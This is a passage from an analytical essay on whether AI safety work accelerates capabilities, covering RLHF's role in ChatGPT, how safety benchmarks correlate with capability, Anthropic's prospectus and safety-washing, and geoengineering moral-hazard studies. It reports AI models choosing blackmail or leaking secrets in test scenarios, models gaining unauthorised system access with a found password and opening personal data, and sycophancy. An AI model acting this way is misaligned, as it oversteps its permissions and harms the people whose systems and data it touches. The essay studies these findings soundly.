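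Sydney is therefore weak evidence about RLHF, but one participant in the argument over it usefully suggested that RLHF modestly improves a model's best answers and has a larger effect on how often it gives terrible ones. A big company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about the terrible answers. If so, tests of average quality understate RLHF's value because they miss the drop in terrible answers, which is also what made models safer.

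### Ten billion dollars, in weeks

The critic who proposed the $10 billion figure guessed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023. That total could easily swing by half, depending on the market and on which products took off. If products account for half of that swing, their share is $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to be responsible for 8 to 20 percent of that to reach $10 billion. The critic thought this was plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

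Christiano first objected that if credit on this scale were right, GPT-3, better chips, Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI would all deserve similar sums, and together they would explain far more than the whole variation in AI investment. He later said in the critic's defence that when causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

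Even if the sum is right, turning it into time takes further assumptions. Suppose that 1 percent more money makes AI progress half a percent faster. An extra $10 billion a year then has the following effects:

| Total AI investment per year | How long the extra money lasts | How much each extra dollar counts | AGI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 1 year | Same as others | 0.5 weeks |
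| $200 billion | 1 year | Same as others | 1.3 weeks |
| $200 billion | 4 months | Same as others | 0.4 weeks |
| $50 billion | 1 year | Same as others | 5 weeks |
| $200 billion | 1 year | Four times as much | 5 weeks |
| $200 billion | 3 years | Four times as much | 16 weeks |

Participants in the discussion argued for each of these changes except the three years. Christiano thought GPT-4, released less than four months after ChatGPT, would probably have drawn investors' attention anyway. The critic thought money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and so should count three to five times as much. Another reader thought the totals were far too high. This reader calculated that for four large technology companies to spend $50 billion each, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, and guessed a total nearer $50 billion for the major companies together.

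These assumptions are all plausible, but they give results ranging from three days to almost four months. The two sides' own estimates were closer together. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated the effect of a lasting 2 to 5 percent rise in investment at one to two weeks, or less than a week if the rise lasted only a year.

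The critic also worried that regulation might become much harder to pass once Microsoft and Google were both racing to build AI. Another reader expected the opposite, since large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors can't.

All these estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. The critic credited RLHF with at least half the effect, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano would give it much less. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought this probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten.

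### Whether others would have built it

Christiano thought that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their income, unless some cruder method worked just as well. According to him, ChatGPT came from the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher who had moved to language models after GPT-3's success and would have done "this or something else equally good".

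The critic thought Schulman was a poor example because he too cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up AI. Better evidence would be a team with no ties to Christiano that had built its own version. The critic knew of no other capabilities lab that had built one by the time ChatGPT was released, except Anthropic, which many of the same people had joined. This point is strong for 2022 but much weaker for 2024, because by then every company could see from ChatGPT what its own chatbot lacked.

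The critic also recalled, while admitting the memory might be wrong, that before ChatGPT Christiano had doubted RLHF would have such a large commercial effect, because researchers who wanted better products would already have been working on it. If the memory is right, the failed prediction shows that a useful technique can go several years with mainly safety researchers working on it.

Christiano had his own doubts about the timing of RLHF. He had wanted it early so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. But most of that follow-up work didn't succeed on GPT-3, and interesting results took models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He considered this the best argument against the value of his work, because researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked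 with small models.

If that is right, RLHF came too early to do much for safety in its first few years, though it helped launch ChatGPT. Christiano still defends the work, partly because it gave researchers practice in turning theories into working systems.

He suspects that safety-minded people accelerated AI more through work other than safety research. Some of them helped OpenAI train GPT-3 when most of the field was slow to see how much could be gained by making models larger. They did this deliberately, expecting a big advance in capabilities. This wasn't safety research by the definition used here, even if concern about safety was one of their reasons. If he is right, the AI safety *community* has sped up AI more than its safety research alone has.

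Christiano estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about helping capabilities, their research alone would speed up AI progress by less than 1 percent. Even a tenth more people working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only about 3 percent, because they would get in each other's way and computing power would still be limited. He presented this as a starting point that the facts of a particular case could overturn, and RLHF may well be such a case.

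### Interpretability and other safety work

It is harder to find another example of safety research that has contributed as much to AI capability as RLHF. In another exchange from the same period, Christiano argued that most safety work on real problems makes products more valuable. A company like Google hesitates to release a system that confidently states falsehoods, so research on honesty makes release easier, as does work on robustness. He thought interpretability often helped too, especially when engineers learned something meaningful from it about what a model was doing.

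A safety researcher replied that making a product more valuable speeds up AI much less than making a model more intelligent does. The researcher couldn't name a leading model that interpretability had made more accurate. Training an image model to resist inputs designed to fool it even made it worse at recognizing ordinary images.

Another participant expected interpretability to inspire better model designs, and pointed to H3, a design from late 2022. Its inventors had tested their ideas on small pattern-completion tasks, one of which came from interpretability research at Anthropic. H3 shows that interpretability can contribute to new designs, but it is one experimental design, far from a product with 100 million users. Showing that interpretability has sped up AI would require finding an improvement in a leading model that engineers wouldn't have made without interpretability research.

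Safety researchers have had a clearer influence on how the industry measures capability. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people can't easily answer with a search engine. Its creators built it for experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers now publish their models' GPQA scores as a sign of ability, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GPQA as half of its measure of capability. A good test gives companies something to compete on, but nobody has estimated how much this one has sped them up.

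The meaning of "scalable oversight" has drifted in the same direction. Ren and colleagues complained in 2024 that people increasingly used the term for methods that made models better at mathematics.

### Do safety scores just follow capability?

Researchers can't observe how AI would have developed without RLHF, but they can check whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for each model's capability. They put their 26 chat models' scores on the dozen capability tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense, into a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

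Principal component analysis, a standard technique, then found the set of weights, PC₁, that spread the models out most. Each model's capabilities score is the weighted total of its test scores, B · PC₁. One number can summarize a model's capabilities because models that are good at one test are usually good at the others. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models.

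Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety test, then calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is the same, and −100 percent means it is reversed. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant safer. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

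| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions (used in oversight research) | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people vote for | 62.1% |
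| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (violations) | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

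Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked model capability. A test's subject didn't reliably predict whether its scores would. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both about moral behaviour, but doing well on ETHICS takes knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI scores depend on how the model acts.

The way researchers calculate a score can matter just as much. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70 percent confidence, 70 percent of them are right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which adds the gap between confidence and accuracy to a second term. In its simplest form, that term is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always gives 90 percent confidence has no calibration error, but still scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An equally well-calibrated model that is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24, which is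 worse. So the Brier score partly measures accuracy. Among chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of the calibration gap alone.

When scores on a test closely track capability, a better score is poor evidence that a company did anything extra for safety. Ren and colleagues give an example from BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions state the answer in the text, and scores on those questions had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. Google DeepMind still reported those scores as a measure of safety.

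A property can still be valuable when the correlation is high, since people are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, however it got that way. The correlation also doesn't establish the cause. Rich companies might spend more on both larger models and safety training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues still found a correlation of 69.7 percent for TruthfulQA among base models, which haven't had the training that turns them into chatbots.

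Smaller models can also do well on such tests. Scores on preference tests like Chatbot Arena correlate with capability across models, yet RLHF let a small model beat one more than a hundred times its size at giving answers that people liked. The correlation covers only the models that companies happened to build, so it can't show what a new technique would do to one of them.

Low and negative correlations also need careful interpretation. The negative correlation for biological weapons is almost automatic, because a weak model contains little biological knowledge and so passes the test. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, but they still advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that won't go away as models grow. That advice is sensible if scale will eventually solve the other problems, but until then people will be using models that still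 have them.

### Newer tests

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 tests. It examined whether tests meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability tests mostly did, but tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly with others of the same kind, and sometimes not at all.

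Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with tests of capability than with other tests under the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strong but negative. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't depend on one generation of AI.

Some safety tests were measuring capability instead of safety. One question in BBQ, a test of bias in language models, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias. Companies releasing a new model often report BBQ as their only measure of bias, so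 a company could appear to have reduced bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

Tests graded by another language model resembled each other more because they shared this method than because they covered the same subject. Part of the apparent link between safety and capability may therefore come from how researchers set and mark the tests. Desai and colleagues also point out that weak agreement between safety tests needn't be a fault, because "safety" covers many things and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

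Wang and colleagues compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 acting as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email. More capable models did better on customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 60 percent. In made-up scenarios where an agent could resort to blackmail or leak secrets, more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −44 percent. This correlation shrank to −16 percent when the researchers enlarged the group to 40 models, so it may not be real. Capability correlated only weakly with resistance to jailbreaks, at 8 percent in the original group and 34 percent in the enlarged one.

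Correlations from a small sample can easily mislead. In R-Judge, one of the agent tests, a model reads records of what agents did and identifies the unsafe ones. Across nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records correlated 85 percent with general knowledge, but across 20 models the correlation was only 16 percent. Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models, so their middling figures deserve less trust than their extreme ones.

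R-Judge's main score rewards models for catching unsafe records but gives too little credit for recognising safe ones. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. Another test, AgentHarm, counts an agent as safe if it tries to do something harmful and fails. A model can therefore look safe because it is incompetent, and making it more capable would lower its safety score even if it attempted harmful tasks no more often than before.

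*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on how AI agents fail, also finds that capability and safety improve only partly together. Training agents to behave safely reduced their vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety work is just capability work.

Differences between companies are further evidence against it. Wang and colleagues found that similarly capable models from different developers could differ a good deal in safety. In the blackmail and leaking scenarios, 85 percent of Mistral Large's decisions were harmful, compared with 1 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. The comparison included only a few models from each company, and it can't show which of a company's choices caused the differences.

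## What AI companies gain and lose from their safety work

A company that makes its models safer than its rivals' has to pay for the extra work, which may or may not attract enough customers and recruits to justify the expense. Anthropic had to tell investors what it expected when it filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares on 26 October 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic calls itself a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people it affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

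### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic told investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may draw companies to its products. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the company's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. That would cost Anthropic money even if its own models were not involved, so a company in its position has a selfish reason to give safety methods away.

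Anthropic also warned that its precautions could slow its progress on capabilities relative to rivals. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces several related passages. In one, Anthropic told investors that the rules it campaigns for could "slow our growth relative to competitors". In another, it wrote that regulators had used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, and could set stricter requirements for it than for companies that disclose less. It listed losing key staff as another risk, and said its models might fall behind if it allocated its computing power badly. Safety research competes with other uses for that computing power.

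Investors can sue a company that misstates or omits an important fact in its prospectus, so these statements deserve more trust than an advertisement. But a company also has a legal incentive to warn about everything, since it can point to the warning if its shares later fall. Anthropic's warning that precautions could slow it down doesn't show that they have, and its statement about positioning doesn't show how many customers that positioning attracted.

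The length of the warnings isn't much of a guide either. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section of Anthropic's filing at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the risk section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, was 50,400 words long. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is written for potential investors, so it is a poor source of information about the harm a company might do to other people.

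Mills calls the filing unusually candid, and compared with other companies' filings it is, since hardly any company tells investors that its technology could threaten humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He is comparing the filing with what Anthropic has said elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and a sentence about what advanced AI "could" do is mild compared with that figure.

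### Whether customers pay for safety

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. Net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as they had earlier.

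These figures measure demand but can't show what causes it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on selling to businesses. Anthropic also gets much of its revenue through a small number of customers and sales channels, so a few big buyers can change the totals for reasons specific to them.

A buyer who asks for a "safe" model usually wants one that follows instructions and doesn't make things up, or one that keeps the company's data private. Those features benefit the buyer, whereas protection against a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who bought from another company. Suppose a safeguard removes a 1 percent chance of an attack that would cost the world $100 billion. The safeguard is worth $1 billion on average. A customer that would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage gains $100,000 from it, even if that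 customer buys from a rival and leaves others to support the careful company. Unless the customer fears being blamed, it has no selfish reason to pay extra.

Surveys often mix different kinds of safety together. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. When it asked why companies moved to a new language model, 46 percent cited security and safety, 44 percent price and 42 percent performance. An IT manager could choose "security and safety" without having thought about biological weapons, so the result is weak evidence that customers reward careful developers. Menlo also observed that some companies had moved from GPT-4 to Claude after a new Claude model became the best available, which suggests they moved because of its capability.

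Spending in 2026 suggests that customers care a lot about model quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a period when several Claude models disappointed people and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions seasonal effects and problems with how one model, Fable, retained customers' data. If safety had been the main attraction, weaker models should have mattered less. But the third quarter also began with reports that Claude had broken into real computer systems, so Anthropic's reputation for safety may also have suffered.

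To separate the motives, researchers could offer buyers pairs of contracts that differ in price, accuracy, data protection and whether outsiders have tested the model's safeguards against catastrophe, then estimate how much more buyers would pay for each feature. If buyers would pay nothing extra for the catastrophe safeguards, a company would keep funding them only if the law required it or it felt morally obliged to. The evidence so far fits that result, since rivals have advertised looser biological safeguards as an advantage. It also suggests that the safety work that speeds up AI by attracting customers is mostly work that makes models reliable.

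### Recruits

Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it hire at the start. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). They came from OpenAI and elsewhere to join a company that took the danger of AI seriously. Anthropic has since become one of the leading developers of AI, with more than 5,000 employees.

Whether the recruits drawn by a company's safety work speed up AI as a whole depends on what they would have done instead. Suppose safety work draws 100 people into capability jobs at one company, and 80 of them would otherwise have done the same jobs for a rival. The recruits add only 20 people to capability research, though rivals may add more by hiring newcomers to replace the 80. If some of the 20 would have done safety research elsewhere, safety research has also lost people.

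Readers of 80,000 Hours have argued with it about whether it should help with this hiring. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong forum, asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs on its job board. He argued that OpenAI had broken its word to its safety researchers and pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. He also argued that readers trusted 80,000 Hours and would take a listing as a recommendation.

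Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first. But he didn't consider a listing an endorsement of the employer. The board existed to point people to jobs where they could do good, including some at organisations he disagreed with. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings down to security jobs and jobs working directly on safety.

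That compromise works only if people hired for safety work keep doing it. Remmelt's complaint was that managers can reassign them to other work. The history of RLHF offers some support for this, because part of the team that developed it went on to apply it to OpenAI's products. Someone could settle the dispute by recording what people who took jobs through the board were working on two or three years later. Asking them what other jobs they had been considering would also help.

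### A promise of 20 percent

Arnold's complaint about broken promises referred mainly to Superalignment, a team OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its 2023 supply of computing power. If the company's total computing power tripled every year and the team's allocation stayed the same, the team's share would fall to about 7 percent after one year and 0.7 percent after three. A reader who remembered only "20 percent" would have expected far more than OpenAI had offered.

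OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even the smaller amount. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing 20 percent. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

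The Superalignment team still did real research. It published experiments in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. When OpenAI announced the team, it also tried to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. If any of them came from capability research, the team drew people from capability work into safety, the reverse of what critics worry about.

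Leike then joined Anthropic, so by neglecting its safety researchers, OpenAI lost one of the best known to a competitor. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic, Third Senior OpenAI Figure to Make the Switch* lists two people who later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, followed in August 2024. Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, joined the pretraining team, which the same article describes as the source of a model's basic capability. A reputation for care may have helped attract him, but so may the chance to work at a company that was ahead of its competitors.

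### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the campaign against safety advocates in September 2026, had also worked on pretraining. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought their safety work was inadequate for companies under so much pressure, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

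Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him the next day. He wrote that people at the company really believed AI could kill everyone, and that he thought Anthropic was trying its best. But he added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they weren't clearly on track to find one.

Coxon's motives are easier to check than most. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he was also criticising. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners".

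Lansing gives a less flattering reason for Anthropic's openness about the danger. When Amodei also affirmed Coxon's concerns, the company had already drafted a prospectus that admitted the danger, so denying it in public would have been awkward. That may explain why he spoke when he did, though he had been worrying about superintelligence since 2013.

Coxon's case and Anthropic's early history both show that someone can take the danger seriously and still spend years making models more capable. But Coxon was already in the industry, at OpenAI, before he joined Anthropic, so he isn't an example of someone drawn into building AI by a company's safety work. The early employees who came from the safety community are better candidates, but what they would have done without Anthropic is mostly guesswork.

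A company that hires people because they care about safety also risks losing them, and the public listens when they leave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them.

### What caution has cost

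Anthropic's most expensive dispute has been with the American government. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

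Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely took its side, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That is an uncomfortable precedent for alignment researchers, whose work aims to give developers more influence over how their models behave.

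Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Strictly speaking, these risks come from limiting what customers may do with a model. A company could do extensive safety research and still sell to the Pentagon without conditions.

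Companies can also lose by being open about danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, highlights the company's warning that its public positions could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. A company that investigates its own failures has more such documents to hand over. But OpenAI was subpoenaed too, so the investigation isn't simply a punishment for Anthropic's reputation.

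Anthropic has also given up sales by holding models back, as it did with Mythos. In the third quarter it earned about $5.7 billion a month. If withholding a stronger model reduced that by only 5 percent, each month of delay would cost about $280 million.

### Would a marketer pay this much?

These costs can help show whether a company is sincere about safety. A company interested only in marketing takes a precaution if looking careful earns it more than the precaution costs. A sincere company also takes precautions that lose money, as long as its leaders value preventing harm for its own sake more than the money lost. Both companies would take a profitable precaution, so outsiders cannot infer a company's motives from one.

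To be evidence that a company is sincere about safety, a cost also has to be foreseeable. Suppose that looking careful is worth $1 billion to a company but carries a 10 percent chance of a $5 billion backlash. The expected cost is $500 million, so a company that cared only about marketing would take the gamble. If the backlash then happened, it would look for a way out. What a company does after a backlash is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than what it did before.

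By this standard, the Pentagon dispute counts against the idea that Anthropic's caution is only marketing. The government made the consequences of refusing clear in February, and eight months later the company was still fighting in court. A company interested only in marketing could have chosen safety claims that annoyed nobody in power. But giving in would also have hurt Anthropic, because many employees had joined for its principles and some customers presumably liked them. Anthropic also had the money to hold out, since its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

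The political consequences are harder to interpret. Lansing points out that companies get good publicity from being vocal about their own risks, and that supporting California's SB 53 gave Anthropic an example to cite. Anthropic told investors that its campaigning might provoke retaliation and went ahead anyway. It may have acted from conviction or because it expected the rules to suit it, and a company, or even one person, can have both motives.

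### Safety-washing and work that falls short

Safety-washing means presenting work or conduct as safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. The word comes from greenwashing, which means exaggerating how good a product is for the environment. People disagree about whether safety-washing requires an intention to deceive. Intentions are hard to prove, so comparing a company's claims with its actions is more practical.

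Sincere safety work can still leave people in great danger. A company might spend exactly what it promised, report the results honestly and still have no idea how to align superintelligence, which is the situation Hubinger's statement describes. That would be a good reason to stop the company from building superintelligence, but it wouldn't be safety-washing.

Several comparisons can help to tell the two apart:

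| What to compare | If the company is safety-washing | If its work is sincere but insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Resources promised and delivered | It takes credit for resources it doesn't provide | It provides them, but the problem needs more |
| Good and bad results | It publishes mostly flattering results | It publishes its failures as well |
| Safety findings and releases | Bad findings never change a release | Bad findings sometimes delay or stop one |
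| Speeches and lobbying | It praises regulation and works against it in private | It supports the same rules in both places |
| What it tells different audiences | The danger grows or shrinks to suit the listener | The danger stays about the same |

OpenAI does badly on the first comparison. It got a year of credit for promising the 20 percent and, if Fortune's sources were right, didn't provide it. The people who made the promise may well have meant it. Demand for ChatGPT had made chips scarce, and the leaders of the team resigned when they couldn't get what they needed. But OpenAI could have told the public that its plans had changed. A sincere promise can become safety-washing if a company stops trying to keep it but continues to benefit from having made it.

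Anthropic does better at publishing its failures. Mills notes that the company told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose this in October, but it had already reported incidents of this kind in July.

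Anthropic's lobbying is harder to judge. Lansing objects that the company opposed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. This objection omits that after lawmakers amended SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to a Politico report that Lansing cites, Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Anthropic would be unlikely to write such a bill if it wanted no regulation, but it might do so to look strict while keeping control of most decisions.

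Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus counts against Anthropic on the last comparison. If its alignment chief tells the public that there is no plan, investors should hear that just as plainly. Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later the company announced a delay of its own, so in that respect it may have understated its caution to investors.

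It also matters who inside a company can insist on safety when it becomes expensive. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the ordinary shareholder vote, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its value as a safeguard will be clearer if the trustees ever want to stop something the founders want to do.

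## Do people relax when a remedy is on offer?

A company's safety work may also lead voters and lawmakers to press less hard for regulation if they expect that work to succeed. Researchers have studied whether drivers and patients relax in a similar way, but the closest parallel to the AI debate is solar geoengineering.

The leading proposal for solar geoengineering is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would cool the Earth as a large volcanic eruption does. According to *Facts and Myths*, from the solar geoengineering information website SRM360, this would be cheap compared with large-scale emissions cuts. But it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air and the oceans, and temperatures would rise quickly if the spraying suddenly stopped. Experts therefore agree that emissions would still have to fall. Many people worry that the public will lose interest in cutting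 emissions after hearing about a cheaper remedy.

The legal scholar Albert Lin compared geoengineering research to an insurance policy, with the government as the insurer and the public as the policyholder. People who feel insured may worry less about climate change, but the research could also alarm them. Someone who learns that scientists are seriously considering spraying sulphuric acid into the sky may decide that climate change is worse than they thought. Researchers call this a "clarion call". News about AI alignment could also have either effect, since people learn from it both that a danger exists and that experts are working on it.

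Geoengineering is also convenient to study because most people know little about it. An experimenter can tell one group about it but not another, and see whether the two groups behave differently.

### Reading about a remedy

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran one of the most careful tests. In March 2022 they recruited 2,500 Americans online for a study of current topics, and kept the 2,284 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Everyone read three short texts. Two, about abortion and gene editing, helped hide the purpose of the experiment. The last text differed by group. One group read about climate change and solar geoengineering, including its risks, another about climate change and ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and another about racism.

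Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering quiz questions about the texts. They could keep the money or give it to one of three charities, one of which worked on climate change. They also saw links to three real petitions and answered questions about their opinions and plans. To encourage honesty, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo paid a bonus to people whose answers were more common than other participants had predicted.

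| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about cutting emissions | Read about solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

None of the differences between the geoengineering group and the racism group was statistically significant. Failing to find an effect doesn't prove there isn't one, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect they could rule out. They ruled out a change of 5 percentage points in donations to the climate charity and 6 points in clicks on the climate petition.

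Those limits are wide relative to the number of donors. Only about 15 percent of people gave to the climate charity, so a fall of 5 points would mean losing a third of them. The data support a somewhat narrower range. The best estimate is that reading about geoengineering raised the share who gave by 0.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 3.9. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out losing almost a fifth of the donors.

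In one comparison, however, people who had read about ordinary ways of cutting emissions were more inclined to cut their own than people who had read about geoengineering. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo hadn't planned this comparison. They don't count the result as moral hazard, because the geoengineering readers were about as willing to cut emissions as people who had read nothing about the climate. But it suggests another way a remedy could do harm. If a newspaper has room for one climate article and runs one on geoengineering, its readers miss the article that might have encouraged them to cut emissions.

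In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan and colleagues (2025) compared the two messages more directly. They gave 2,509 Americans a short explanation of global warming and divided them into four groups. One read that cutting emissions was essential, one read a balanced description of solar geoengineering, one read both, and one read nothing more. Everyone then rated eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards.

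No message changed average support by a statistically significant amount. Reading both messages raised it by an estimated 0.053 standard deviations, which is tiny. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ.) But the geoengineering message made people less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts (by 0.144 standard deviations) and more worried that delay would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies (by 0.195).

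About 70 percent of these readers recognised the technique as one that some experts find promising, compared with about 20 percent of the others. They seem to have understood the remedy and found it alarming, though that didn't make them noticeably keener on climate policy.

Whether people relax can depend on how the remedy is described. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that some descriptions of geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, among both conservatives and others. A very optimistic description, which suggested that the world wouldn't have to do much more about climate change, had this effect, but a more moderate one in the same experiment didn't.

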